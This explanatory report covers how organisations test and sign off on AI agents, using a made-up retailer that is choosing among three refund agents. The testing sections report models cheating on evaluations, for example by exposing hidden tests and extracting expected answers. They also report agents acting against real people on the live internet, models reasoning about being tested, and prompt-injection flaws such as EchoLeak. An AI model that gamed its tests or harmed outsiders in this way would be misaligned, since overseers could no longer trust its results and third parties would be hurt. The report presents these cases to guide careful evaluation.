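# Decision rules and human sign-off in choosing which AI agent to deploy

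## What is being decided, and by whom

An AI agent is a language model combined with tools, instructions and permissions so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The model itself takes in and produces text. Software around the model scans its output for requests to use a tool, such as a search of customer records or a call to a payment system. If the permissions allow it, the software runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next step. This loop continues until the task is complete or the software passes it to a person. Companies already use agents to prepare insurance approvals, help sales staff and sort reports of computer faults.

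Deploying an agent means putting it to real work, inside the organisation or for its customers. The organisation often has several agents to choose from, and it has to test them, weigh their safety against cost and speed, and have someone approve the result. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies produced in collaboration with the consultancy Capgemini, compares taking on an agent to hiring an employee, because in both cases the organisation assesses abilities, grants access, arranges supervision and adjusts all of this as trust grows or shrinks. The resemblance is only structural. An agent has no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to protect, so someone in the organisation has to answer for what it does.

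In this fictitious example, a retailer handles about one million refund requests a year, which its clerks now decide. It is comparing three agents, A, B and C, each of which could read a request, look up the order, apply the refund policy and pay the customer. The retailer has defined two acts in advance as unacceptable, making an unauthorised payment and disclosing another customer's data, and it calls these severe violations. A slow or clumsy reply is a lesser defect. At this volume, even one severe violation per 10,000 requests would come to about 100 a year.

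### The candidate

Each of the three agents being compared is a candidate, which here means a model version together with its software, permissions and monitoring. The retailer has to judge the whole combination, because the same model can be safe enough in one setup but not in another.

Suppose a customer types into the refund form that a manager has already approved a payment to a different bank account. Language models sometimes follow instructions planted in the material they read, a weakness called prompt injection. In one arrangement, the agent can only draft a recommendation, a clerk makes the payment, and the payment system sends money only to the card that paid for the order. In another, the agent holds the payment credentials and fills in the account number itself. The model may make the same mistake in both, but the money can go to the different account only in the second. Similarly,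 if the look-up tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders, the model has no other customer's data to disclose.

The clerk in this example is a weaker safeguard than the restriction on the card. People who approve many actions tire and start to defer to the machine's recommendation, as the World Economic Forum warns, whereas the payment system applies its rule to every request. According to the Forum's playbook, much of the risk depends on whether the surrounding design lets an agent send messages outside the company, change records, export data or trigger payments. A company therefore authorises the whole agent for one particular workflow, and may need a separate authorisation to use the same technology in another.

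The model version matters too. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had agents in use or in pilot, and found that instructions, software and tests become fitted to one model's behaviour. A newer model can break a working agent, so some teams keep an old model running beside its successor. A test result therefore applies to the configuration that was tested. If the supplier of agent B swaps the model, or the retailer raises the amount B may pay, the retailer has a new candidate, and the old test results are at best a guide.

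### Releasing a model and choosing an agent

Before the retailer can choose an agent, a developer (the company that builds the model or the finished agent) has to decide to release it. Developer and retailer both have to predict behaviour in real use from tests they ran beforehand, and both lose money by waiting. Someone at each company also has to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards.

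They work from different evidence, though. A developer can examine how it trained the model, test a version without its safeguards, and look for abilities that no retailer would think to test, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. But it cannot know what each customer will connect to the model, or how much harm a mistake will do there. The retailer knows its own refund policy, its payment tools and its customers, but it probably sees the model only through an interface and the supplier's documents. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models, whose inner workings the developer keeps private.

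The World Economic Forum divides the documentation the same way. Developers document the agent's skills, intended uses, known limitations, training methods and safety assumptions. Adopters, such as the retailer, define the job, the limits of the agent's authority, the actions that need a checkpoint and the evidence they will require. A developer's report that its model resists most planted instructions is a good reason to shortlist the agent, but the retailer still has to find out how often that agent would pay the wrong person when using the retailer's own tools. Standard model benchmarks often miss tool misuse and failures that spread between connected systems.

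In practice, a company can be both developer and customer. Seventeen of the 20 teams in the interviews had written their own agent software around the model. A retailer that does this is the developer of everything in the candidate except the model, and it cannot expect the model's supplier to provide evidence about anything but the model.

People disagree about how far a customer should rely on a developer's own judgement that a model is safe. Vellante (2026), in *The AI control gap*, argues that the decision needs independent oversight with enforceable authority. He calls the White House accord of 29 September 2026 a good starting point because it provides for external assessment and for an independent board committee at each signatory company. However, he notes that it creates no public authority with mandatory access or penalties.

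### The options besides A, B and C

The retailer can decline all three agents, which is easy to forget when comparing them. It can then keep its present system or, if the agent was meant for a service that nobody performs today, not offer that service. It can also deploy one of the agents with narrower permissions than the supplier intended.

The test should include the present system, because clerks also misdirect payments, and unless the retailer knows how often, it cannot tell whether an agent would do better or worse. Only 39% of the practitioners whom Pan and colleagues surveyed had compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26% reported that no meaningful baseline existed. Measuring a baseline is hard partly because the old arrangement often combines human procedures, older programs and documents. Among those who did evaluate alternatives, 83% preferred the agent.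 That figure is biased towards agents, because it comes from people whose agents were in use or in pilot. An organisation that tried an agent and went back to its clerks would not appear in it.

Ordinary software may also be enough. The World Economic Forum proposes asking whether the organisation can define success without specifying every step. If the retailer can write down each step of a refund decision, it needs conventional automation, which is more predictable and easier to maintain. An agent makes sense for requests where the goal and limits are clear but the steps are not, such as a long complaint about three parcels, one of which never arrived.

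Narrower permissions are already common. Fortune (2025) reported on a survey of 603 business and technology leaders in which 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine operational tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or processes outside the core business. Some teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues gave agents read-only access, so an agent could report a fault in a computer system but an engineer had to repair it. Others released the agent to employees first, where errors would do less harm. The retailer could let agent B draft decisions for clerks, or pay only small refunds, and widen its powers later. The retailer would give up part of the saving and would have to test the narrower version as a separate candidate.

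### The people who decide

Five roles recur in decisions of this kind, although in a small company one person may hold several of them.

| Role | Task | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Designs and runs the tests, including safety evaluations, which test whether an agent causes harm rather than whether it completes its task | A test engineer who runs A, B and C on the same refund requests |
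| Safety reviewer | Judges whether the evidence supports deployment, and advises for or against | A member of the risk department |
| Business owner | Defines the job and answers for its cost and results | The head of customer service |
| Person who signs | Approves or refuses the deployment, and accepts the residual risk | A named executive |
| Board | Sets how much risk the company will bear, and holds the executives to it | The board of directors |

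Sign-off is the recorded approval of a deployment by a named person with authority to refuse it. In its playbook, the World Economic Forum spreads the underlying decision rights more widely. It wants a named owner for defining the agent's role, granting it authority, accepting the risk, supervising its consequential actions, and approving later changes. Experts in the work decide what performance is acceptable. Before an agent goes live, both the "deployment owner", roughly the business owner, and an "accountable risk owner" have to approve it. The deployment owner also has final accountability for the release. This gives the person with most to gain from an early start a large say in it, and the risk owner's separate approval limits that influence. The Forum tells organisations to decide in advance who will resolve disputes when value, speed and risk conflict and the people responsible for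 operations and for risk cannot agree, but it leaves the choice of who that is to them.

Boards often encounter the subject through incidents. Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Gulf for IBM, and 80% said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the previous year (Market Business News, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). Of those organisations, 40% changed their governance policy in response. The question did not separate boards from senior managers, and IBM sells services in this field.

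These people have different incentives, mainly because the cost of delay is easier to see than the harm that review prevents. If agent B would save the retailer a known sum each week, the business owner can calculate the cost of each week of review, but nobody can identify the unauthorised payment that one more test prevented. Companies' reasons for building agents show the same imbalance. Of the practitioners surveyed by Pan and colleagues, 80% cited productivity and 12% cited risk mitigation, whose benefits take much longer to measure. In a poll of 500 leaders in the US technology industry by EY (2026), 85% put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting. An evaluator on the team that built the agent shares that team's deadline. The safety reviewer has the opposite incentive, since a failure after approval reflects on the reviewer, while the cost of needless delay falls on someone else's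 budget. The person who signs can suffer for either mistake, and the board usually sees only what executives bring to it. Slow review can also defeat its own purpose. Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026) reports, from interviews with 154 executives collected by Amazon Web Services, that some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it.

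### How organisations approve agents at present

The most detailed evidence on practice comes from Pan and colleagues, who gathered 306 survey responses between April and November 2025, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot, in addition to their 20 interviews. Of the 31 respondents who answered the question on evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check outputs and 52% used another language model as a judge, often together with a human check. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set, a fixed collection of tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give two versions to different groups of live users. A/B testing a refund agent exposes customers to its failures, and a short trial may miss a violation that occurs once in 10,000 requests. The researchers recruited respondents largely through their own professional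 networks, and they present the results as a picture of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Testing before deployment has not reliably kept failures away from customers. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August 2026 survey of 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members. Among those whose organisations test before deployment, 61% knew of at least one agent or language-model feature that had passed internal testing and then caused a customer-facing failure within the past year. This figure doesn't measure how often tested agents fail, because it counts organisations with at least one such case. The August respondents were also more cautious than a separate group surveyed in July about letting agents change live systems based on automated tests alone. At organisations with autonomous agents,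 42% expected to keep human review of such changes for the foreseeable future, compared with 20% in July, while 32% already allowed some changes without it. Both groups were self-selected.

Larger organisations do give agents real authority, though less often over money. For a separate study, EY (2026) surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in July and August and found that 60% of their organisations used agents for customer-facing tasks and 21% let agents initiate financial transactions. By that measure, the retailer would be in a minority if it let an agent pay refunds. Only 65% of the organisations could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. The leaders were describing their own organisations, and EY advises companies on the subject.

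It is often unclear who approves an AI system. *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a survey by OneTrust, a vendor of governance software, in which only 5% of respondents said that coordination and accountability were clear across the whole life of an AI system. In EY's February poll, technology executives said that 52% of department-level AI projects ran without formal approval or oversight. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half said that their AI could act on its own (Pogorelec, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 2026).

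Even with a clear chain of approval, approvers need criteria to judge an agent against. *AlphaEval* (2026), a project to build agent tests from companies' real requirements, included a survey of 27 companies that make AI products. In 19 of them (70.4%), developers did the testing as a side task, and 63% of the companies had low confidence that a model update improved the product. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria.

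## Writing the criteria before the results are known

An organisation with no explicit criteria decides how to judge its agents while looking at their results. It can avoid this by writing a short document before the first test run that states what the tests will measure and what result a candidate needs. A pre-committed criterion is a measure and pass mark that an organisation sets in writing before anyone has seen the candidates' results.

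Some companies already work this way. Rose (2026), in *How Munchkin and Artera Ship AI Fast*, interviewed an engineer at Artera, whose agents talk to patients by voice and text. Before each release, one language model plays patients, such as someone who wants an appointment or is calling in an emergency, and a second model grades the agent's replies for accuracy, tone and safety. Artera does not release an agent that scores below 95%. It also requires the agent to choose the right tools every time, and it lists a 100% pass rate on safety checks among its measures. This is the company's own account, and it omits the number of test conversations, which matters because passing all of 20 safety checks is much weaker evidence than passing all of 2,000.

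### The retailer's document

The retailer's criteria could fit on two pages. The most important is a safety gate, a requirement that a candidate must meet whatever its other merits. A candidate passes if the upper bound on its severe-violation rate is at most 1%. The upper bound is the highest true rate compatible with the test results at 95% confidence. The retailer uses it instead of the observed rate because an agent can avoid violations in a short test by luck.

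| Item | What the retailer writes |
|---|---|
| Severe violation | Making a payment that the refund policy does not authorise, or disclosing one customer's data to another |
| Test set | Past refund requests, plus invented ones that contain fraud or planted instructions; identical for A, B and C, and hidden from their suppliers |
| Number of runs | The same for each candidate, entered before the first run; no extra runs after a bad result |
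| Pass mark | An upper bound of at most 1% on the severe-violation rate |
| Ambiguous runs | Two graders judge each one without knowing which candidate produced it; if they cannot rule out a severe violation, it counts as one |
| Decision rule | A candidate that fails the gate is out; among those that pass, the best on cost and speed wins, with weights set in this document; if none passes, the clerks carry on |
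| Tie-break | Fewer severe violations, then fewer blocked attempts at one |
| Amendments | Only the executive who signs may amend the document, on the safety reviewer's written advice; each amendment carries its date, its reason and a list of the results already seen |

The definition of a severe violation may be short, but it needs careful thought. Suppose the policy allows refunds for 30 days and an agent pays one on day 31. The payment is unauthorised, but clerks may also pay late refunds as a goodwill gesture. If the retailer has not decided in advance whether this is severe, the graders will decide when they already know how their decision would affect the candidate's result.

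Blocked attempts raise a similar problem. An agent may try to send money to a new bank account and be blocked by the payment system. This isn't a severe violation, because the candidate includes its permissions. The attempt is still informative, because the block may be the only thing that kept the model's mistake from costing the customer money. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent safety, recommends judging an agent by its intermediate steps as well as its final output, since an early error can grow into a harmful action later. The retailer therefore logs blocked attempts separately. These logs also make the tie-break usable, because two candidates with no violations in the same number of runs have the same upper bound.

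How serious a 1% rate is depends on the test requests. Half of them might be attempted fraud, which is much harder to handle than the retailer's ordinary traffic. But if the test requests were typical, a true rate of 1% would produce 10,000 severe violations in a year of a million requests, which no retailer should accept. The gate is a minimum for staying in the comparison, and a candidate that barely passes it may be fit only for a small trial with low payment limits. A stricter gate would require much more testing. An agent needs about 300 runs without a severe violation to show a rate below 1%, and about 30,000 to show a rate below one in 10,000.

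An evaluator can most easily bias a result without lying when a run is ambiguous, for example because the order look-up crashed halfway through a request or the log is incomplete. Evaluators can find a respectable reason to discard each such run if they hope agent B will pass, or to keep it if they dislike B. The retailer can allow a repeat run when its own equipment failed, provided that the evaluator logs both attempts and applies the rule to all three candidates.

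### One set of runs, three results

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June showed how much a scoring rule can matter. METR (2026), the organisation that ran it, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

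GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

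| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs. Discarding the cheating attempts was not a neutral choice, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

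The choice of rule could also change the order of the candidates. At 11.3 hours, as Transformer notes, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. A buyer who preferred OpenAI's model and had not yet decided how to score cheating could have found a reason to rank it first. METR already had a standard rule and published the alternatives alongside it.

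No scoring rule is cautious for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure is strict when a buyer wants a capable agent. In a test for dangerous abilities, the same rule gives the most reassuring score, because a model that breaks into its test environment gets no credit for the skill involved. The criteria therefore have to state the purpose of the measurement as well as the scoring rule. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a fair comparison needs the same task instructions for every candidate.

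METR was measuring ability, and the retailer is mainly counting violations, so the size of the swing does not apply here. But the retailer faces the same problem, because a refund agent can cheat too. It might mark a difficult request as resolved without resolving it, or find the correct decision in a file that the evaluator left accessible. The retailer should decide to count both as failed tasks before it knows which agent does them most.

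### Why timing matters

Suppose the head of customer service favours one agent because it is fast, and the agent then does badly on severe violations. The head can accept every test result and still argue that the retailer has exaggerated the importance of these violations, or that speed was always the purpose of the project. Either argument might be right, but once the results are out, nobody can tell whether the head would have made it if the favourite had been slow and safe.

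*Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) reports hiring experiments on this behaviour. Participants favoured men for a stereotypically male job, such as chief of police, and women for a stereotypically female one. They changed their view of what the job required, treating whatever credentials the applicant of the favoured sex had as the important ones, but did not claim that the applicants' strengths differed by sex. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' sex.

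This study of pre-commitment is probably the one closest to choosing an agent. Participants compared candidates with different strengths, and the experimenters varied when participants fixed the criteria, so the result supports a causal claim. However, the preference came from gender stereotypes, whereas a preference for an agent more often comes from a deadline or a budget. The applicants were also fictitious, and no colleagues pressed the participants to reconsider.

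### Evidence from medical trials

Medicine has tried pre-commitment on a large scale. Drug researchers now usually have to enter their main outcome, such as deaths from heart disease, in a public register. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

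The comparison is not an experiment, and Kaplan and Irvin say that it cannot establish a cause. They did make some rival explanations less likely. For instance, the later trials did not test treatments against tougher alternatives, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier trials. Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the Institute had become more involved in running the trials. The dates also weaken the case that registration caused the difference, because 12 of the 25 later trials began before 1997, the year of the law that created the register, so their researchers could have registered them only after starting work.

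In 12 of the 25 registered trials, the treatment had a significant positive effect on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, almost half of the trials might have reported a success. An agent evaluation also produces many measures, including cost per request, speed, customer satisfaction, accuracy and several kinds of error. With three candidates and a dozen measures, nearly every candidate will be best at something, and its supporters can present that as what the retailer wanted all along.

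Registration alone does not keep people to their plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared the reports of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015 with the plans made before each trial. In 58 of the trials (87%), the discrepancies required a letter of correction. The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned main outcomes and only 55% of the planned secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that forbids this, but they published only 23 of the 58 letters.

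Goldacre and colleagues made no claims about motive, and some of the changes may have been careless or even sensible. They cite an earlier review in which eight studies had looked at how switching affected the results. Switching favoured statistically significant findings in about half of the trials. A company's internal test is probably easier to distort than a published trial, because outsiders cannot compare the report with the plan. The retailer's safety reviewer should therefore make that comparison line by line, and the final report should include every criterion in the document, even the uninteresting ones.

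### Who should write the rule

The medical evidence concerns researchers who wanted a positive result. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) provides the closest evidence on business decisions. It reports controlled experiments in which senior executives had to decide whether to continue with a failing new product, and they showed a strong tendency to continue. The researchers then tested five methods meant to improve such decisions.

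Better information did not help executives much, and neither did asking them to commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own. The two aids that worked best were committing executives to a rule set in advance that they had not written themselves, and bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop or continue. Bringing in a new person worked marginally better than the rule, but none of the aids removed the bias completely.

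This seems to conflict with the hiring experiments, in which criteria that people set for themselves worked well. One possible explanation is that the hiring participants set their criteria before they had a favourite, while the executives wrote their stopping rules for a launch they already believed in. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006), a follow-up by the same group, gives some support to this explanation. It varied whether managers had taken part in the original decision and how positive their initial beliefs were. Managers persisted with a failing product even when they had not taken part in the original decision, because they improperly used their initial positive beliefs when bad news arrived.

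Biyalogorsky and colleagues also propose a way in which this could happen. They represent a manager's overall judgement as a sum in which each factor counts according to its importance:

overall judgement = (weight 1 × factor 1) + (weight 2 × factor 2) + …

New information about a factor should change the manager's view of that factor, but not the weight the manager gives it, unless the information also shows that the factor matters more or less than the manager had thought. The weight may nevertheless tend to move in the same direction as the news, so that when a product does worse than expected on some factor, the manager starts to think that the factor matters less.

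Suppose a manager gives safety and speed a weight of 0.5 each, and the supplier's documents suggest that an agent scores 8 out of 10 on both, for an overall score of 8. Tests then reduce the safety score to 4. With the original weights, the overall score falls to 6. If the manager now changes the weights to 0.2 for safety and 0.8 for speed, it falls only to 7.2. The change removes more than half of the bad result's effect, even though the manager has accepted the new safety score.

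The retailer should therefore have the criteria ready before the suppliers' demonstrations as well as the tests, because a good demonstration is enough to create a favourite. The head of customer service can propose the weights for cost and speed, but someone else, such as the safety reviewer, should set the 1% gate. It also helps if the executive who signs did not choose the suppliers and has not already promised the board a saving. Even a new decision-maker may be biased towards agent B after hearing for months how good it is.

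These experiments apply best to a later decision, whether to withdraw an agent that is already at work and producing disappointing results. The retailer has less to defend before deployment, but a company that has signed a contract, built the connections to its payment system and announced a launch date is in much the same position as one that has launched. The retailer can prepare for the later decision by writing the conditions for withdrawal into the same document.

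### When the criteria are wrong or incomplete

The retailer sets its gate when it knows least about the agents, so it may set the gate at the wrong level. For example, the clerks themselves may misdirect more than 1% of payments on the hardest requests, and the gate might then exclude an agent that is safer than the present system. The retailer can reduce this risk by first running a small pilot on its clerks' past decisions, or on an agent that is not a candidate. Some risk will remain, so it makes sense to write criteria down in advance only if the organisation can correct a bad one later.

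Dated amendments solve most of this problem. When Goldacre and colleagues assessed the medical trials, they counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers had declared the change, because such changes are often justified. They followed the same rule when they added two measures at the end of their own study, disclosing that these weren't in their original plan and explaining why they added them.

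An amendment at the retailer might state that on 9 March the executive reclassified refunds paid one day late as lesser defects, because clerks pay them as goodwill. It would also state that the evaluator had by then reported results for agent A but not for B or C. The old wording stays in the document, and the evaluator reports the results under both versions, so readers can see whether A passes only under the new one. A change that lowers the gate itself after the results are out deserves more suspicion, and the retailer should then retest all three candidates on new requests.

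Fixing the test in advance also carries a risk, because a supplier that knows the test requests can adjust its agent to handle them perfectly without making it any safer on other requests. The retailer can publish the rule and keep the test cases secret. Suppliers need to know that an unauthorised payment is a severe violation and that the bound is 1%, but not the 40 ways the evaluator will try to provoke such a payment. A case also stops being useful once the retailer has described the failure to the supplier, so a second round of testing needs new cases.

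The test cases must be kept secret from the agent as well as its supplier. GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to expose tests that METR had hidden from it, so the retailer should keep the expected answers on a system that no candidate can reach. Even then, an agent may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and hiding the cases does little to prevent this. Realistic test requests help somewhat, as does continued monitoring after deployment.

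Some dangers will still be missing from the document. Qi and colleagues describe their list of risks as illustrative and expect new ones to emerge as agents change. They give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. A buyer who had tested only how the assistant handled its user's requests would have missed the flaw.

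Suppose the evaluator notices agent C advising customers to describe undamaged goods as damaged so that the policy allows a refund. C has made no unauthorised payment and disclosed no data, and it may pass every criterion, yet the retailer should not deploy it. The document therefore needs one more rule, that an unforeseen finding can block a candidate but can never reverse a failure. If agent B fails the gate, being unexpectedly good at calming angry customers does not change that result.

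The rule treats good and bad surprises differently because more people will search for the good ones. A failed candidate has supporters who want the saving, and among a dozen measures they will usually find one on which it excels, as the heart researchers could have done in almost half of their trials. Fewer people look for unforeseen dangers. However, a reviewer who dislikes a supplier can abuse the power to block by searching until they find a fault. The retailer can limit this by requiring the reviewer to describe the finding in writing, show the runs in which it occurred and check the other candidates for the same fault. The retailer will still sometimes reject an agent that would have done well, but that agent can return in a later round, under criteria that name the new danger and with test cases it has not seen.

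## Testing the candidates so that their safety can be compared

Once the retailer has fixed its criteria, it can start testing. The evaluator has to keep everything except the agent the same, so that any difference in results between A, B and C should come from the agents.

### Equal conditions

Every candidate gets the same refund requests, the same order look-up and payment tool, and the same permissions. Each agent keeps its supplier's software, because that software is part of the candidate. All three work on a copy of the retailer's systems, with invented customers and a payment tool that records payments without sending money.

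The candidates also need the same limits on time and cost per request, because an agent allowed more attempts usually solves more tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that raising the usual limits on computing changed how capable agents appeared and how fast the best ones seemed to improve.

The cap can greatly affect the results, as one of AISI's own tests shows. In Zero Energy, a simulated company network, OpenAI's models had to gain control of protected computers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. With a 24-hour limit, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs would have counted as failures, and readers of the scores would have mistaken a difference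 in speed for one in ability. The retailer can avoid this by recording the cost and time of every run beside its result, which researchers call a cost-controlled comparison.

Test conditions that are equal on paper may differ in practice. In Zero Energy, a wrongly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A fault like this distorts a comparison if only one candidate finds it, so the evaluator should read a sample of complete logs before counting any results.

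Agents also cheat at different rates. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's security tests, which range from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between cheating and ability. A refund agent can report a request as resolved when it is not, so the retailer should count successes from the payment records.

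### Repeated runs

A language model's output is partly random, so the same agent may handle a request correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure an agent's consistency. The evaluator runs each task several times and scores it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, then averages the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time.

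Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. One completes the same 80 of 100 requests every time and fails the other 20, so its consistency is 1. The other completes each request in eight runs out of ten, so its consistency is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. With the first agent, the retailer can find out what the 20 failed requests have in common and send such requests to clerks. It cannot do that with the second, because that agent may fail any request.

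Consistency is one of four groups of measures that Rabanser and colleagues use. Robustness compares an agent's success under normal conditions with its success when a tool fails, a database returns its fields in a different order or a customer words the same request differently. Predictability measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, which matters if the agent is supposed to hand difficult cases to a clerk. Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results.

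Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of model releases, the models' ability rose considerably but their reliability rose only a little. A supplier's announcement that its new model completes more tasks is therefore weak evidence that the agent has become more reliable. The researchers also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent could have a high average and still cause catastrophic harm 1% of the time. They did not study deliberate attacks, so the retailer has to add tests for those itself.

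For attacks, the evaluator needs to count attempts as well as requests, since a fraudster who fails can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is 14%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, includes results from Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems. Gray Swan used 1,810 prompt injections. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

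However, testing an agent once on each of 1,000 different requests reveals more about how it will handle unseen requests than testing it five times on each of 200, because an agent that falls for a particular fraud will probably do so in most of the five runs. The retailer therefore counts severe violations over 1,000 different requests, run once each, and measures consistency separately by running a smaller set ten times.

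### Tests with and without safeguards

A test of the complete candidate, with all its safeguards, has to decide whether the agent passes. A second test with some safeguards removed shows how much the result depends on them.

OpenAI's workplace tests of GPT-6 Astra did both. The models worked in email, sales and project-management software, where unclear instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely, but every task had a safe solution. In half of the tests, the models also had a confirmation policy, a written instruction on when to stop and get the user's approval. The table shows how often two kinds of harm occurred. GPT-5.6 Terra is another OpenAI model.

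| Harm | Confirmation policy | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | No | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions | Yes | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | No | 9.6% | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | Yes | 4.6% | 8.8% | 4.5% |

With the policy, Terra made unauthorised transactions almost as rarely as Astra. Without it, Terra made more than three times as many. A buyer who saw only the results with the policy could consider the two equally safe, without knowing that Terra depends much more on an instruction that a careless administrator could delete. The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks. OpenAI designed these cases to cause mistakes, so the percentages do not predict how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

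Removing safeguards makes the test itself dangerous. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its security tests had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. This happened in 10 of the 122 runs, which used several models. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, whose protective filters AISI had turned off. Before removing any safeguard, the retailer should disconnect the test copy from the real payment network, the company's email and the internet.

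### Scoring without knowing the candidate

A grader who knows that the head of customer service wants agent B may unintentionally judge B's doubtful cases more leniently. The evaluator can prevent this by giving each log a random number, removing names, prices and running times, and mixing the logs of all three agents. Agents also have recognisable writing styles, so where possible graders should rely on the record of actions rather than the agent's description of them, for example when checking whether a payment went to the right card.

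Language models can do much of this work. In AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, models graded the logs using detailed instructions, which researchers refined and checked against human judgement. The retailer could first have two people grade a random sample of the logs, and use the automatic grader only if it catches nearly all the violations they find. Overall agreement is a poor guide because violations may be rare. If 3 logs in 1,000 contain a violation, a grader that never reports one agrees with the humans 99.7% of the time. The grader should also be a different model from the ones the candidates use, since a model may make the same mistake about the refund policy when grading as when making decisions.

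### The retailer's results

After 1,000 runs per candidate, the retailer has these results:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 92% | 88% | 84% |
| Cost per task | $0.40 | $0.55 | $0.90 |
| Time per task | 40 seconds | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Severe violations | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Observed violation rate | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Upper bound (95%) | about 1.9% | about 0.8% | about 0.3% |

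The bound for C is the easiest to derive. If an agent's true violation rate is p, the chance that it gets through one run without a violation is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 1,000, this gives p = 0.3%. When p is small, the solution is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This shortcut is often called the rule of three. If the test requests were typical of the retailer's million requests a year, C's clean record would be compatible with up to about 3,000 violations a year.

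For an agent with some violations, the bound is the rate at which that many or fewer would have a 5% chance. The number on top of the fraction grows with the count:

| Violations found | Upper bound | Bound after 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 0.8% | 7,800 |
| 12 | 19.4/n | 1.9% | 19,400 |

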